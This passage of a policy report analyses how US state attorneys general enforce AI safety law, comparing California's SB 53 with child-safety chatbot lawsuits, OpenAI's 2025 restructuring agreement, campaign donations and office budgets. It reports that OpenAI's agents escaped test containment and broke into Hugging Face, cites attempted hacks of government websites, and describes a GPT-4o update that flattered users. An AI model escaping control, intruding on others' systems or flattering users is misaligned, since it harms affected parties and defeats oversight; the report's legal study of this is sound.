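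Bonta may have been waiting for evidence. He writes that the full extent of OpenAI's violations is unknown because the company has not been open about them. An AG who lacks internal records might sue on the claims he can already support and ask the court to let him add others later. If the one-year limit applies, Bonta would probably have to add a penalty claim over the July break-in by July 2027. The incident definition and the lack of an injunction are the best-supported reasons for relying on older law, but neither fully explains why the complaint has no SB 53 claim.

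### How much money each law offers

Bonta appears at first to have given up a lot of money. If, for illustration, a court treated 80 of the incidents OpenAI admitted as one violation each, SB 53 would allow up to $80 million in penalties. The UCL would allow up to $200,000 against each of the two defendants, or $400,000 in total.

| | SB 53 | UCL |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $2,500 |
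| Ceiling for 80 incidents | $80 million | $400,000 across two defendants |
| Violations needed to reach $80 million | 80 | 32,000 |
| Injunction | Not listed | Available |

The SB 53 figure is almost certainly too high. Losing control of a model does not by itself violate the statute, so for each incident Bonta would have to prove that OpenAI failed to make a required report, failed to follow its framework or made a prohibited false statement. If all 80 incidents resulted from one weakness in how OpenAI ran its tests, a court might well find only a few violations. The court would also base each penalty on the violation's severity, and many of the incidents may have been minor.

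The UCL figure is probably too low, because Bonta can count misleading communications instead of incidents. In the pelvic mesh case against Johnson & Johnson, the courts counted the company's misleading communications and imposed a penalty of about $302 million at $1,250 per violation, which implies roughly 240,000 violations. OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users, so the total would quickly pass 32,000 if a judge counted even a small fraction of the times customers received a misleading assurance about safety. Bonta would have to show which statements reached customers and how often. A technical document that few customers opened would support far fewer violations than a message shown to everyone who signs up.

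An order to give up profits could be worth more than either penalty, but the amount would be hard to calculate. OpenAI's experimental models had no customers, so Bonta would have to show how unsafe testing contributed to the company's earnings from products it later sold. The chance of recovering more money may have made the older laws more attractive, but it isn't clear from the statutes alone which would bring in more.

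### Why Bonta sued in November

Bonta filed the lawsuit 13 days after he won re-election. He may have waited until voters and donors could no longer punish him for suing one of California's best-known companies, but there are other possible explanations for the timing.

He served the subpoena less than five weeks before the election and presumably needed time to see how OpenAI responded. His complaint cites OpenAI research on supervising more capable models that appeared around early November, so he could hardly have filed it in its present form much earlier. He could have sued in October with less evidence and added the rest later, as AGs sometimes do. But he won easily, so the election probably gave him little reason either to hurry or to wait.

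Other AGs acted before the vote. Brenna Bird in Iowa and Kris Kobach in Kansas, both in close races, sued OpenAI in October over ChatGPT's alleged harm to users. Their timing seems to fit the idea that AGs who need votes file early, but any of several other differences from Bonta could explain it. Their cases concerned harm to consumers from a product already on the market, while his depended on a break-in that had become public only in July. Their states also differ from his in party and in how much they depend on the AI industry. Internal records showing when Bonta's lawyers first recommended a lawsuit, and whether anyone asked them to wait, would be far better evidence than the filing date.

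## Child-safety chatbot cases compared with frontier safety cases

While there was no public case under SB 53, attorneys general wrote to AI companies, investigated them and sued them over harm to children. No law required them to do this, so these actions show where attorneys general put their effort when they can choose. Several of the lawsuits also include claims about frontier safety, so the two kinds of case overlap.

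### From letters to lawsuits

On August 25, 2025, 44 AGs from both parties wrote to 12 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, about chatbots that held sexual conversations with children. The letter cited internal documents in which Meta allowed its AI assistants to flirt with children as young as eight, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Demands Companies End Predatory AI Interactions with Kids* (2025). A second bipartisan letter in December included a demand for independent audits. The Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Continues Fight to Protect Children* (2025) summarizes the letter's demands as more quality control and other safeguards for chatbots.

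Kentucky's Republican attorney general, Russell Coleman, sued Character.AI in January 2026 under the state's consumer protection and data privacy laws. Character.AI's chatbots play fictional or real characters, and many of its users have been teenagers.

In Florida, Republican James Uthmeier began with a criminal investigation. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026) says prosecutors had reviewed conversations between ChatGPT and the gunman in a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. On June 1 Uthmeier also filed a civil suit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Four of the ten counts in the complaint (Florida Attorney General, 2026) rely on the state's consumer protection law, and the others are negligence, gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraudulent misrepresentation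 and public nuisance.

OpenAI moved the Florida case to federal court, where it went to Judge Aileen Cannon (WQCS, *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*, 2026). The complaint accuses OpenAI of breaking a federal children's privacy law, but only to show that its conduct was unfair under Florida law. That wasn't enough to give a federal court jurisdiction, and the case returned to state court in September (Mealey's, *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court*, 2026).

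Less is public about a joint inquiry into OpenAI. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026) reported in June that a coalition of AGs had asked the company for information on a wide range of topics, and that OpenAI said it was cooperating. There is no known official count of the states involved.

On October 14, eight AGs sued OpenAI in their own state courts. Seven were Republicans, and the eighth was Arizona Democrat Kris Mayes. Zweifel-Keegan writes in *A view from DC*, a commentary for a privacy professionals' association, that the AGs filed separately because they want to try their cases before local juries.

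| Action | Party mix | Legal basis | Demands or remedies | Status, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter to 12 companies, August 2025 | Bipartisan, 44 AGs | Warning | Protect children from sexual conversations | Not binding |
| Letter on harmful chatbots, December 2025 | Bipartisan | Warning | Audits, testing and other safeguards | Not binding |
| Kentucky v. Character.AI, January 2026 | One Republican | Consumer protection, data privacy | Penalties, injunction | No judgment known |
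| Florida v. OpenAI and Altman, June 2026 | One Republican | Consumer protection, negligence, product liability, fraud, nuisance | Penalties, damages, injunction | In state court, no judgment known |
| Inquiry into OpenAI, June 2026 | No official list known | Requests for information | Company information | No public result known |
| Eight suits against OpenAI, October 2026 | Seven Republicans, one Democrat | Consumer protection, plus privacy, negligence or nuisance in some states | Penalties, data deletion, limits on testing | No judgment known |

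Far fewer AGs filed lawsuits than signed the letters. The 44 signatures show that child safety on chatbots is a politically safe subject for both parties, but they don't show that all 44 offices would pay for a case.

*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) noted that the October group was also small compared with the 42 AGs who took part in the 2023 litigation against Meta. But the Meta suits came about two years after AGs announced their investigation, and the June coalition may still be working. The eight October plaintiffs shared lawyers, so the party mix could also reflect which offices those lawyers approached.

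### Why these cases are attractive

Families and journalists had gathered much of the evidence before any state sued OpenAI. Florida's complaint quotes a lawsuit by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT. Its account of the university shooting draws on a suit by a victim's widow. The rest comes largely from news reports, academic studies, OpenAI's own publications and former employees' public statements. Uthmeier could therefore file an 83-page complaint without first winning a subpoena dispute. By contrast, evidence that a developer ignored its frontier AI framework is usually inside the company.

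A parent can also explain the harm to a jury in a way that no witness to a skipped safety test can. Uthmeier has used this advantage in public by presenting the competition among frontier developers, an abstract subject, as a choice that hurts children. The Week's *Florida sues OpenAI, says ChatGPT harms kids* quotes him as saying that Altman and ChatGPT had "chosen the AI race over the safety and security of our kids".

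Consumer protection law also requires less proof than SB 53's rule against false statements. In Florida, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. Zweifel-Keegan's list of Arizona's claims includes false statements about safety and suitability for teenagers, hidden design features that make users dependent, and unlicensed medical and legal advice. Consumer protection lawyers have handled versions of all these claims about other products.

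The possible penalties are also large. Florida can seek up to $10,000 for each willful violation, and it alleges in its complaint that tens of thousands of ChatGPT users in the state are under 13. If a court found one willful violation for each of 10,000 such children, the maximum would be $100 million. An AG would need 100 violations of SB 53, each penalized at the $1 million maximum, to reach the same total.

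AGs had also made similar claims before. Bernard and Hendrix found that the October complaints repeat two of the main claims against Meta: that the company manipulated users to keep them engaged, and that it collected children's data without proper consent. Meta settled claims by nearly every state in August, so AGs had a recent example of such claims leading to a payment and changes to a product.

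The cases could still fail. To win its negligence and product liability claims, Florida has to prove that ChatGPT caused harm to people who may already have been ill or violent. OpenAI can also argue that it has changed the product. It introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August, and everything alleged in October may have happened before then, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). The states doubt that the newer version is safer. Common Sense Media, a group that reviews media for families, reported in October that some of the teen version's protections did not work as intended.

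### What polls can show about public attention

An issue is salient when people notice it and think about it without prompting. If salience drives enforcement, AGs should favor child-safety cases because voters find them more vivid, even if voters also worry about catastrophe.

Voters do seem to worry about catastrophic risk from AI. In a 2025 YouGov poll, about four in ten Americans were very or somewhat concerned that AI would cause the end of the human race on Earth. In a Gallup poll that spring, 80% said the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred developing AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. The Gallup question combined catastrophic risk with everyday problems such as stolen data, so it does not show which of them people had in mind.

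The two subjects probably differ more in how much direct experience voters have of them than in how much concern voters express. Florida's complaint cites a 2025 Common Sense Media survey in which 72% of teenagers had used AI for companionship at least once. Many parents can picture the problem in their own home, so it is familiar to them in a way that frontier risks are not, since hardly any voter has dealt with a model that escaped its developer's control.

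Asking voters whether they are concerned about an issue is a poor guide to what an AG would gain from a case, because people can say they are concerned about everything on a list. A better poll would have the same voters choose between an AG who sued over a chatbot's harm to a child and one who sued a developer for ignoring its safety framework, then say whether that choice would change their vote. The polls lack this comparison, so they are consistent with the salience explanation but add little support to it.

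### The Hugging Face incident as a test

Harm to children can't be the only reason AGs act. Fifteen Republican AGs wrote to OpenAI on August 3, 2026, 13 days after the company admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, an incident with no known harm to children. The August 2025 letter about children came about as quickly, 11 days after Reuters published the Meta documents, but 44 AGs from both parties signed it.

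Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, followed with a subpoena on August 21. His office's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) calls the incident a data breach and says the office is looking for violations of the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act. AGs have investigated data breaches for many years, so that label made an escaped AI agent look like ordinary consumer protection work, whether or not it was the best description of the incident.

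The break-in also had a named victim and a story that was easy to follow. The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex had neither, and it has led to no public action. So salience explains the record better than a special concern for children does. AGs responded to vivid events with identifiable victims, and in most of those events the victims happened to be children.

Legal strength could also explain much of this pattern. The Midas Project's case depended on an ambiguous sentence in a company document, while OpenAI had admitted the break-in. To separate legal strength from salience, a researcher would need a case with strong evidence but little public interest, such as one where a developer clearly failed to publish a required report and harmed nobody. If AGs ignored that case too, salience would be a much more convincing explanation.

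### Safety-testing claims in the chatbot suits

The Florida complaint made claims about frontier safety a month before the Hugging Face incident. It accuses OpenAI of falsely claiming that ChatGPT goes through adequate safety testing. According to the complaint, OpenAI moved up the launch of GPT-4o to one day before a competing Google release and compressed months of testing into a week. Altman allegedly overruled safety staff who asked for more time. The complaint also says employees saw the company treat its Preparedness Framework as an afterthought. The Midas Project had accused OpenAI of breaking a later version of the same framework.

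Florida cites another broken promise about safety research. OpenAI pledged 20% of its computing power to a team working on how to control AI systems far more capable than people, but Florida alleges that the team received only 1% to 2%. In the defective design count, Florida also lists human extinction among the dangers that OpenAI's leaders knew about.

Uthmeier moved further toward frontier safety after the break-in. On September 28 he asked for a temporary injunction that, while the case continues, would keep minors off ChatGPT and stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails (Stan (2026), in *Stop calling it safe*). His motion cites the Hugging Face incident, attempted hacks of US government websites and a report that companies and researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents of problematic model behavior (Walker and Lotz (2026), in *Florida asks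 for order to halt ChatGPT development*). Most of the incidents investigated so far had caused no known harm outside the companies. OpenAI answered that it wanted to work with states on industry-wide policies. There is no known ruling on the motion.

Two weeks later, the October complaints combined similar claims. Arizona accuses OpenAI of failing to secure its test environments and hiding the resulting hacks from consumers. Iowa's complaint has a separate count about testing autonomous agents. Fortune reported that a single sentence in Idaho's complaint lists lost loved ones, cyberattacks and "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse." Among other relief, the states seek injunctions that could halt advanced AI testing until OpenAI meets specific safeguards.

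The joint inquiry could also cover testing. *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation*, published in the lawyer's newsletter theinnovationattorney, discusses a GPT-4o update that flattered users and agreed with them too readily, which OpenAI withdrew after four days. It argues that AGs may treat inadequate testing before the release as an unfair business practice. Under that theory, an AG could start with the bad advice a customer received and then investigate how the company tests its models.

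Much of Florida's account of testing comes from journalists and former employees, and no court has yet evaluated it. GPT-4o came out in 2024, before SB 53 existed, so California could not penalize that launch under the act even if everything in the complaint is true. The suits matter more for the evidence they may uncover. If Florida or Iowa obtains internal testing records, California's AG could learn what to ask for, unless a judge keeps the records confidential.

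### Whether child-safety cases displace frontier cases

Child-safety work could take staff and attention away from frontier enforcement. An office has a limited number of lawyers who understand technology companies, and child-safety cases may look like a better use of their time. An AG who has already sued OpenAI over children can also claim to be tough on AI without enforcing SB 53.

So far there is little direct evidence that child-safety chatbot cases take lawyers away from enforcing frontier AI laws. The ten states that sued over chatbots and children are Kentucky, Florida and the eight October plaintiffs. None of them has a frontier AI law like California's, so their lawsuits can't have taken lawyers away from enforcing one. For their attorneys general, consumer cases were the most readily available way to bring frontier safety before a court.

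California is the important test because its attorney general did both kinds of work. In September 2025, Rob Bonta and Delaware's attorney general, who were reviewing OpenAI's plans to restructure, wrote to the company about deaths linked to ChatGPT and asked about its safety precautions. Bonta sued over the Hugging Face incident 14 months later. Child-safety work therefore did not stop him from bringing a major frontier case, but it might have delayed that case or left fewer people to examine the Midas Project's complaint. Staff time records could show whether it did.

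The opposite view is that child-safety cases give an office the expertise, evidence and alliances it needs for frontier cases. The evidence is the most useful, since the suits already cover how OpenAI tests models and whether its managers listened to safety staff. The expertise may be less useful, because a case about teenagers needs psychologists and specialists in age verification, while a case about escaped AI agents needs security engineers. Florida and the October plaintiffs also relied on outside lawyers, who may take much of what they learn with them when the cases end.

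The alliances partly overlap. By mid-October, eight Republican AGs, including Uthmeier, had sued OpenAI over ChatGPT. Six of them had signed the Hugging Face letter according to Pennsylvania's list of signers, and seven according to the list in Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*. Fox's list includes Arkansas, which sued in October, instead of Alaska.

The letter's 15 signers made up 56% of the country's 27 Republican AGs at the time. If they were a random selection of that group, about four or five of the eight would have signed on average. At least six would have signed about 19% of the time and at least seven about 4% of the time, so the strength of this evidence depends on one disputed state.

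Even a real overlap would not show that child-safety work came first. Iowa's AG, Brenna Bird, led the Hugging Face letter in August (Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026)), two months before she sued over ChatGPT. Florida's complaint shows that a child-safety case could raise frontier issues before the break-in. But in Iowa and the other states that sued in October, the break-in may have given AGs material for a consumer case they already wanted to bring. Zweifel-Keegan similarly suggests that AGs took the opportunity to raise a variety of concerns in each suit.

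The benefit to frontier safety could disappear if the cases settle early. Meta's settlement required protections for children on Facebook and Instagram, and OpenAI could offer the October states a similar deal with stricter age checks, stronger parental controls and a large payment. An AG could announce that as a victory for families without having seen OpenAI's testing records. The suits would do more for frontier enforcement if the states obtained those records before settling, or required outside checks on testing as part of the deal.

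## Home-state companies and campaign money

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all headquartered in California, so the AG who enforces SB 53 has to police some of the state's most valuable companies. An AG may go easier on a local company than on a similar one based elsewhere, but local ties can also make a company an easier and more attractive target.

The reasons for leniency are mostly economic. A large company employs voters and pays taxes, and its executives and staff are potential donors. It can also threaten to move. An AG doesn't write the state budget, but one who hopes to be governor won't want to be blamed for driving out a famous employer. The AG can take all of this into account without anyone at the company mentioning it.

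On the other hand, a suit against a local company gets more local news coverage, and the AG can bring it in a nearby court. Clearview AI escaped Vermont's second lawsuit by arguing that it had too few contacts with the state. A California company can't make that argument in California. Voters may also distrust the industry. Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that a backlash in both parties led the AI industry's political committees to change tactics.

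Local companies also want different things from an AG, who can't always please all of them. In December 2024, Meta urged California Attorney General Rob Bonta to stop OpenAI, another California employer, from becoming a for-profit company, according to The Markup (2025).

### California and OpenAI in 2025

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit meant to ensure that highly capable AI benefits all of humanity. It later added a for-profit business, which the nonprofit controlled, and in 2024 it proposed ending that control. Two AGs had a say in the proposal because AGs supervise charities. Bonta had authority because the nonprofit held assets in California, and Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings had authority because OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware. Delaware also has a home-state interest, since companies that incorporate there supply a large part of the state's revenue.

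Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who runs the competing company xAI, asked Bonta to sue OpenAI and Sam Altman on the state's behalf. Bonta's office refused in April 2025, saying the request did not serve Californians' overall interest, according to MLex's *California AG refuses Musk requests to sue Altman, OpenAI* (2025) and Reuters' *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2025). The refusal is weak evidence of favoritism toward OpenAI, because Bonta was already investigating the company and joining Musk would have tied the state to a competitor.

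Bonta was harsher that September, when he and Jennings wrote to OpenAI's board that the deaths of young people who had used ChatGPT were "unacceptable". According to MLex's *OpenAI warned over safety by California, Delaware AGs* (2025), they said that OpenAI's charitable mission required it to deploy AI safely and that their offices would enforce this requirement.

Within days, news outlets reported that OpenAI's leaders had discussed leaving California. SFist (2025) connected the discussions to the AG's review. The Decoder's *OpenAI leaders have discussed leaving California, according to the Wall Street Journal* reported that opposition to the restructuring threatened a $19 billion funding deal. It also reported a spokesperson's statement that the company had no concrete plans to move.

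On September 23, 18 days after the letter became public, Bonta said he was "encouraged" by a talk with Altman and by OpenAI's steps on children's safety (Bloomberg's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025)). A relocation threat could explain the friendlier tone, but real concessions could too, since Bonta was talking about chatbots and children, the subject of his letter.

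### What the agreement lets the attorney general demand

Bonta and OpenAI signed an agreement on October 27, 2025. OpenAI could turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, but the nonprofit would keep control. In return, Bonta agreed not to object. The text, California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), entitles the AG to:

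- quarterly meetings with senior company officials, twice-yearly meetings with a committee of the nonprofit's board, and timely information about OpenAI's operations;
- 21 days' written notice before the nonprofit consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a loss of the nonprofit's power to appoint directors, or a move of either headquarters out of California;
- the facts needed to review those changes, and outside experts at the nonprofit's expense;
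- advance notice of material changes to the authority of the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee.

The committee can halt a model's release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, when they decide safety questions.

Bonta can't order the committee to halt anything. The agreement includes no technical safety standard, schedule of penalties or right to inspect OpenAI's testing. The 21 days' notice gives the AG time to prepare a lawsuit but no veto. Disputes go to San Francisco Superior Court, and neither side can end the agreement alone. Still, the quarterly meetings give California's AG regular access to OpenAI, and SB 53 doesn't provide such access to any developer.

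Under the first clause, both headquarters will stay in California, and the introduction mentions thousands of jobs, more than $1 billion a year in economic benefits, and tax revenue. Altman had assured Bonta about two weeks earlier that OpenAI would stay and expand, according to Asianet Newsable's summary of a Wall Street Journal report. Bonta listed the commitment among the concessions he had won (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan*, 2025).

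This is the clearest evidence that local economic interests mattered in the negotiations. Keeping the headquarters in California could make OpenAI easier to supervise, but that doesn't explain why a document about a charity discusses jobs and taxes. The promise is also weakened by two conditions, the boards' legal duties and the nonprofit's ability to advance its mission.

Delaware provides a rough check on whether Bonta traded safety for jobs. Jennings reviewed the same restructuring for more than a year with outside lawyers and a financial adviser. Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists nearly the same safety terms as California's and no promise about headquarters. If California had weakened its safety terms to protect jobs, one might expect Delaware to have gotten stricter ones, since it had far fewer OpenAI jobs at stake.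 But the two offices worked together, so their results are not independent.

### Leniency or leverage

Critics who thought the AGs had been lenient objected mainly that the nonprofit might have only formal control of the business. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported complaints that the deal was full of holes. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the control was "illusory" because no one had seen the nonprofit impose its values on the business. In Bloomberg's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025), Musk's lawyer called the agreement a "hastily arranged deal", which is hard to reconcile with reviews that had lasted more than a year.

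A year later, the advocacy website *OpenAI Report Card* found that all but two of the nonprofit's 11 directors still sat on the company's board. OpenAI had appointed the second of those two, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, less than two months before the agreement's deadline. The site also criticized OpenAI for dissolving safety teams. The agreement protects the Safety and Security Committee's authority but doesn't set a minimum number of safety staff, so OpenAI could make such cuts without clearly breaking it.

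There is also good evidence that Bonta and Jennings used their leverage. OpenAI first proposed taking control away from the nonprofit, but gave up that plan under pressure from both AGs. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that opposed the restructuring and had no obvious reason to flatter the AGs, counted 20 concessions in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). It called the result "a substantial improvement" on the original proposal, but still thought the outcome contrary to OpenAI's mission.

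Bonta's November 2026 lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in is evidence against the idea that he would protect OpenAI no matter what it did. The agreement had reserved his right to bring other cases, and one of the two named defendants is the nonprofit that signed it.

The suit doesn't show whether the 2025 terms were strong enough. Johnson reported that Bonta now blames a culture at OpenAI that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. The rule about directors was supposed to prevent that. If the regular meetings had worked well, Bonta should have needed fewer subpoenas to learn how OpenAI was testing its models. Records of those meetings would show whether his staff asked about containment before July 2026 and what OpenAI told them.

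Bonta's bargaining position was also unusually strong in 2025, because OpenAI needed his cooperation to raise money. SB 53 doesn't give an AG that advantage, since a developer doesn't need the AG's approval to release a model. The agreement is therefore better evidence of how AGs bargain over a restructuring than of how they will enforce a safety law.

### Whether other states acted sooner or more harshly

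| Subject | Action elsewhere | Home state's action |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Windows monopoly | About 20 states sued, May 1998 | Washington did not join |
| Google's market power | 48 states began a joint investigation, September 2019 | California stayed out, then asked to join the US Justice Department's search suit in December 2020 |
| Amazon's market power | Federal Trade Commission and 17 states sued, September 2023 | Washington did not join |
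| Meta and children's safety | Dozens of states sued, October 2023 | California helped lead the case |
| ChatGPT and children's safety | Florida sued, June 2026; eight more states in October | California negotiated in 2025; no suit known |
| Hugging Face break-in | Alabama subpoenaed OpenAI, August 2026 | California subpoenaed OpenAI in September and sued in November |

Other states often acted before the home state, but that alone is poor evidence of favoritism. If 50 states acted in random order, the home state would come first only 2% of the time. Stronger evidence would be the home state staying out of a case that most others joined.

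By that standard, Washington's absence from both cases is unremarkable. About 30 states (60%) stayed out of the Microsoft case, and 33 (66%) stayed out of the Amazon case. Washington also acted against Amazon on its own. In January 2022 the company paid the state $2.25 million and ended a program that the attorney general said fixed prices with outside sellers.

California's absence from the Google investigation is more striking, because Alabama was the only other state that stayed out. But news reports in 2020 said California was investigating Google separately. California also sued Amazon in 2022, a year before the federal government did. Amazon is based in Seattle but employs many Californians, so the suit is some evidence against the idea that AGs protect large employers.

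Arizona and California each settled with Google over how it tracked people's locations. Arizona sued in 2020 and settled in 2022 for $85 million, or about $11.50 per resident. California settled in 2023 for $93 million, or about $2.40 per resident. California's lower per-resident amount fits the home-state hypothesis, but the gap could also reflect Arizona's two years in court or its AG's run for the US Senate during the case.

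Local companies can also encourage an AG to sue. Two of the states that refused to join the 2001 settlement with Microsoft were home to its competitors. Netscape and Sun were in California, and Novell was in Utah.

In Texas, shared politics are hard to separate from local business interests. Musk moved Tesla's headquarters there in 2021 and the social media company X's in 2024. In November 2023, Attorney General Ken Paxton investigated Media Matters, a group that had criticized X, and a federal judge blocked the investigation as probable retaliation. But Paxton sued General Motors in 2024 over its sale of drivers' data, even though the company has a large factory in Texas.

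The ChatGPT cases support the home-state hypothesis less strongly than they first appear to, because Bonta's inaction was normal for a Democrat. He knew about the deaths by September 2025, and his agreement says only that OpenAI will "continue to undertake measures" to reduce risks to teenagers and others. Nine other states later sued over ChatGPT, but eight of them had Republican AGs, and almost every Democratic AG outside California also declined to sue. Democrats were also investigating the company without suing. *AI Companies Are Funding the AGs Investigating Them* (Moore, 2026) reports that New York Attorney General Letitia James led the coalition that subpoenaed OpenAI in June 2026.

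Florida went further than California by asking the court to hold Altman personally liable (Florida Attorney General's Office) and by suing five OpenAI entities, according to PPC Land (2026). Bonta named two entities and no individual, though his suit concerns different conduct. California was slower than Alabama to investigate the Hugging Face incident, issuing its subpoena more than five weeks later, but it then acted at least as aggressively. No other state is known to have filed a suit devoted to the break-in.

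### Gifts to the attorneys general associations

The Democratic Attorneys General Association (DAGA) and the Republican Attorneys General Association (RAGA) raise money to elect attorneys general. Moore used the two associations' tax filings to track technology companies' gifts from January 2025 to June 2026.

| Company | To DAGA | To RAGA |
|---|---|---|
| Google | $300,000 | At least $250,000 |
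| Amazon | $280,000 | At least $125,000 |
| Meta | $205,000 | $200,000 |
| OpenAI | $200,000 | $75,000 |
| Microsoft | $52,500 | No amount reported |
| Oracle | $50,000 | $25,000 |
| xAI | $25,000 | No amount reported |
| Anthropic | None reported | $250,000 |

The gifts total more than $2 million, and over half arrived in the second quarter of 2026. Google, Amazon and Meta each gave the two associations equal amounts that quarter, which suggests they wanted good relations with whichever party won. OpenAI made its first gift to DAGA in April 2025, while Bonta and Jennings were reviewing its restructuring.

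AI regulation may explain only part of the money. Google gave DAGA much more than in 2020, but Moore found that Meta, Microsoft and Amazon gave it about as much as in earlier years. All four companies had reduced or stopped their gifts to partisan groups for the 2022 elections and have since resumed them, according to The Guardian's *Top US firms that backed Voting Rights Act donate to groups working* (2026). Using 2022 as the baseline would therefore overstate the connection between the recent increase and AI.

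Companies can give the associations far more than they can give a candidate. California limits a donor's contributions to an AG candidate to $9,800 per election in 2025 and 2026, and New York limits a corporation to $5,000 a year in political contributions. A $250,000 gift to an association is about 25 times the California limit. A full account of company money would also have to include direct gifts to Bonta and James, which appear in state campaign records, and gifts from executives and employees.

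### Political committees in the 2026 elections

Most AI political money went to other races. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Chenoweth, 2026) reports that AI-focused committees had raised $107 million and spent $55.5 million in federal races by August 2026. The gifts in the table amount to about 2% of what those committees raised. Citation Needed's *Beneficiaries* gives a broader total of more than $207 million from the AI industry to federal recipients, including candidates and party committees. Moore reported that Meta also committed $65 million to two groups active in state elections, one of them focused on California.

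Delaware's Democratic primary is the clearest case of AI money in an AG's race. A new political group linked to the AI industry paid for a burst of advertising there (Baker, 2026, *AI money floods into Delaware’s race for AG*). Jennings and the challenger, Dwayne Bensing, argued over Jennings's record on regulating technology companies. The advertising probably did not decide the result, since Jennings won easily (Bouthier, 2026, *Jennings easily wins Democratic primary for Attorney General*).

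Campaign spending can also help the candidate it is meant to defeat. Leading the Future, a pro-industry committee, spent heavily against Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act who ran for Congress in New York and narrowly lost. In Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), Encode's Nathan Calvin, who sympathizes with Bores's side, said that Bores had been polling in single digits before the attacks and that the backlash had raised his support. The winner, Micah Lasher, had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, so the race is poor evidence that opposing AI safety laws wins votes.

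AI safety supporters also fund campaigns. Moore reported that a few OpenAI employees gave $245,000 to a safety-focused committee, while OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million to Leading the Future. An AG who wants higher office might therefore consider industry opposition and support from the industry's critics, even if neither side spent anything on the AG's own race.

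### Donations and inaction

If a company gives money to an AG's party and the AG doesn't sue, the gift may not be the reason. The company may have given because it expected an investigation. For example, xAI gave DAGA $25,000 in May 2026, while Bonta was investigating the company over sexual deepfakes and xAI was suing him over a different AI law. A company may also give to officials who already share its views and would not have sued it anyway.

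The public record doesn't show that gifts protected companies from enforcement. OpenAI gave to both associations, and AGs from both parties sued it. They might have sued sooner or asked for more if OpenAI had given nothing, but the lawsuits aren't enough to tell. Gifts to an association are also only indirectly connected to any one AG, because the association collects money from many companies and spends it in many states.

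A stronger test would compare how the same AG treated donors and non-donors after similar conduct, using complaints and investigations as well as lawsuits. Researchers would also need to know when each gift arrived and when the office's lawyers recommended action. They can't yet run this test on SB 53 because California hasn't publicly penalized any developer under it.

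## Budgets, staff and outside lawyers paid by results

An AG willing to sue a frontier developer still needs lawyers, technical experts and several years of funding. California and New York have large legal offices, but only a tiny part of California's budget is for SB 53, and the size of New York's new AI unit is not yet public. Private lawyers sometimes work for a share of what a state recovers, but SB 53's penalties are usually too small to interest them.

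### What the two offices spend

California's AG runs the state's Department of Justice, which has about $1.4 billion for 2026-27, according to the California State Budget's *Criminal Justice and Judicial Branch*. That money pays for police investigators, crime laboratories and criminal records as well as legal work. In January the governor proposed $691 million for the legal division, according to the California Legislative Analyst's Office's *The 2026-27 Budget* (2026).

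New York's AG has a smaller office, with a proposed 2025-26 budget of $391.9 million and a staff of 2,172, according to *Department of Law (AG)* (2025), a summary by PEF, a state employees' union. The budget is about $20 per resident, close to the $18 or so per resident that California spends on its legal division. None of these documents shows how many people in either office work on technology cases.

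While SB 53 was before the legislature, California's Department of Justice estimated that enforcing it would cost $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that. The money would pay for outside consultants and eight staff, including attorneys, analysts, IT specialists and legal secretaries. The department said it could not absorb the cost, according to the California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

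That estimate was for the July 2025 draft, before the legislature relieved the AG of handling incident reports and audit summaries. The governor still requested eight positions and $2.2 million for 2026-27, according to the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026). The eight staff should have more time for investigations than the original plan allowed, unless the department had underestimated the work. The Office of Emergency Services, which now receives the incident reports, would get two positions and $618,000.

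The legislature probably approved the AG's money for SB 53. The enacted budget gives the department $13.5 million to carry out new laws, including AI protections, but doesn't list SB 53 separately. By 2029-30, $2.5 million a year of this will come from the General Fund, the state's main account. SB 53 and two small laws on gun barrels and victim services were expected to cost the General Fund almost exactly that much a year permanently. This is imperfect evidence, because the figures match only if temporary funding for another law ends a year earlier than the governor proposed.

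| Work of California's Department of Justice | Amount for 2026-27 | Source of the money |
|---|---|---|
| Disputes with the federal government | About $28 million (enacted) | General Fund |
| Extra antitrust litigation | $14.3 million (enacted) | Special funds |
| SB 53 | $2.2 million (requested) | General Fund |
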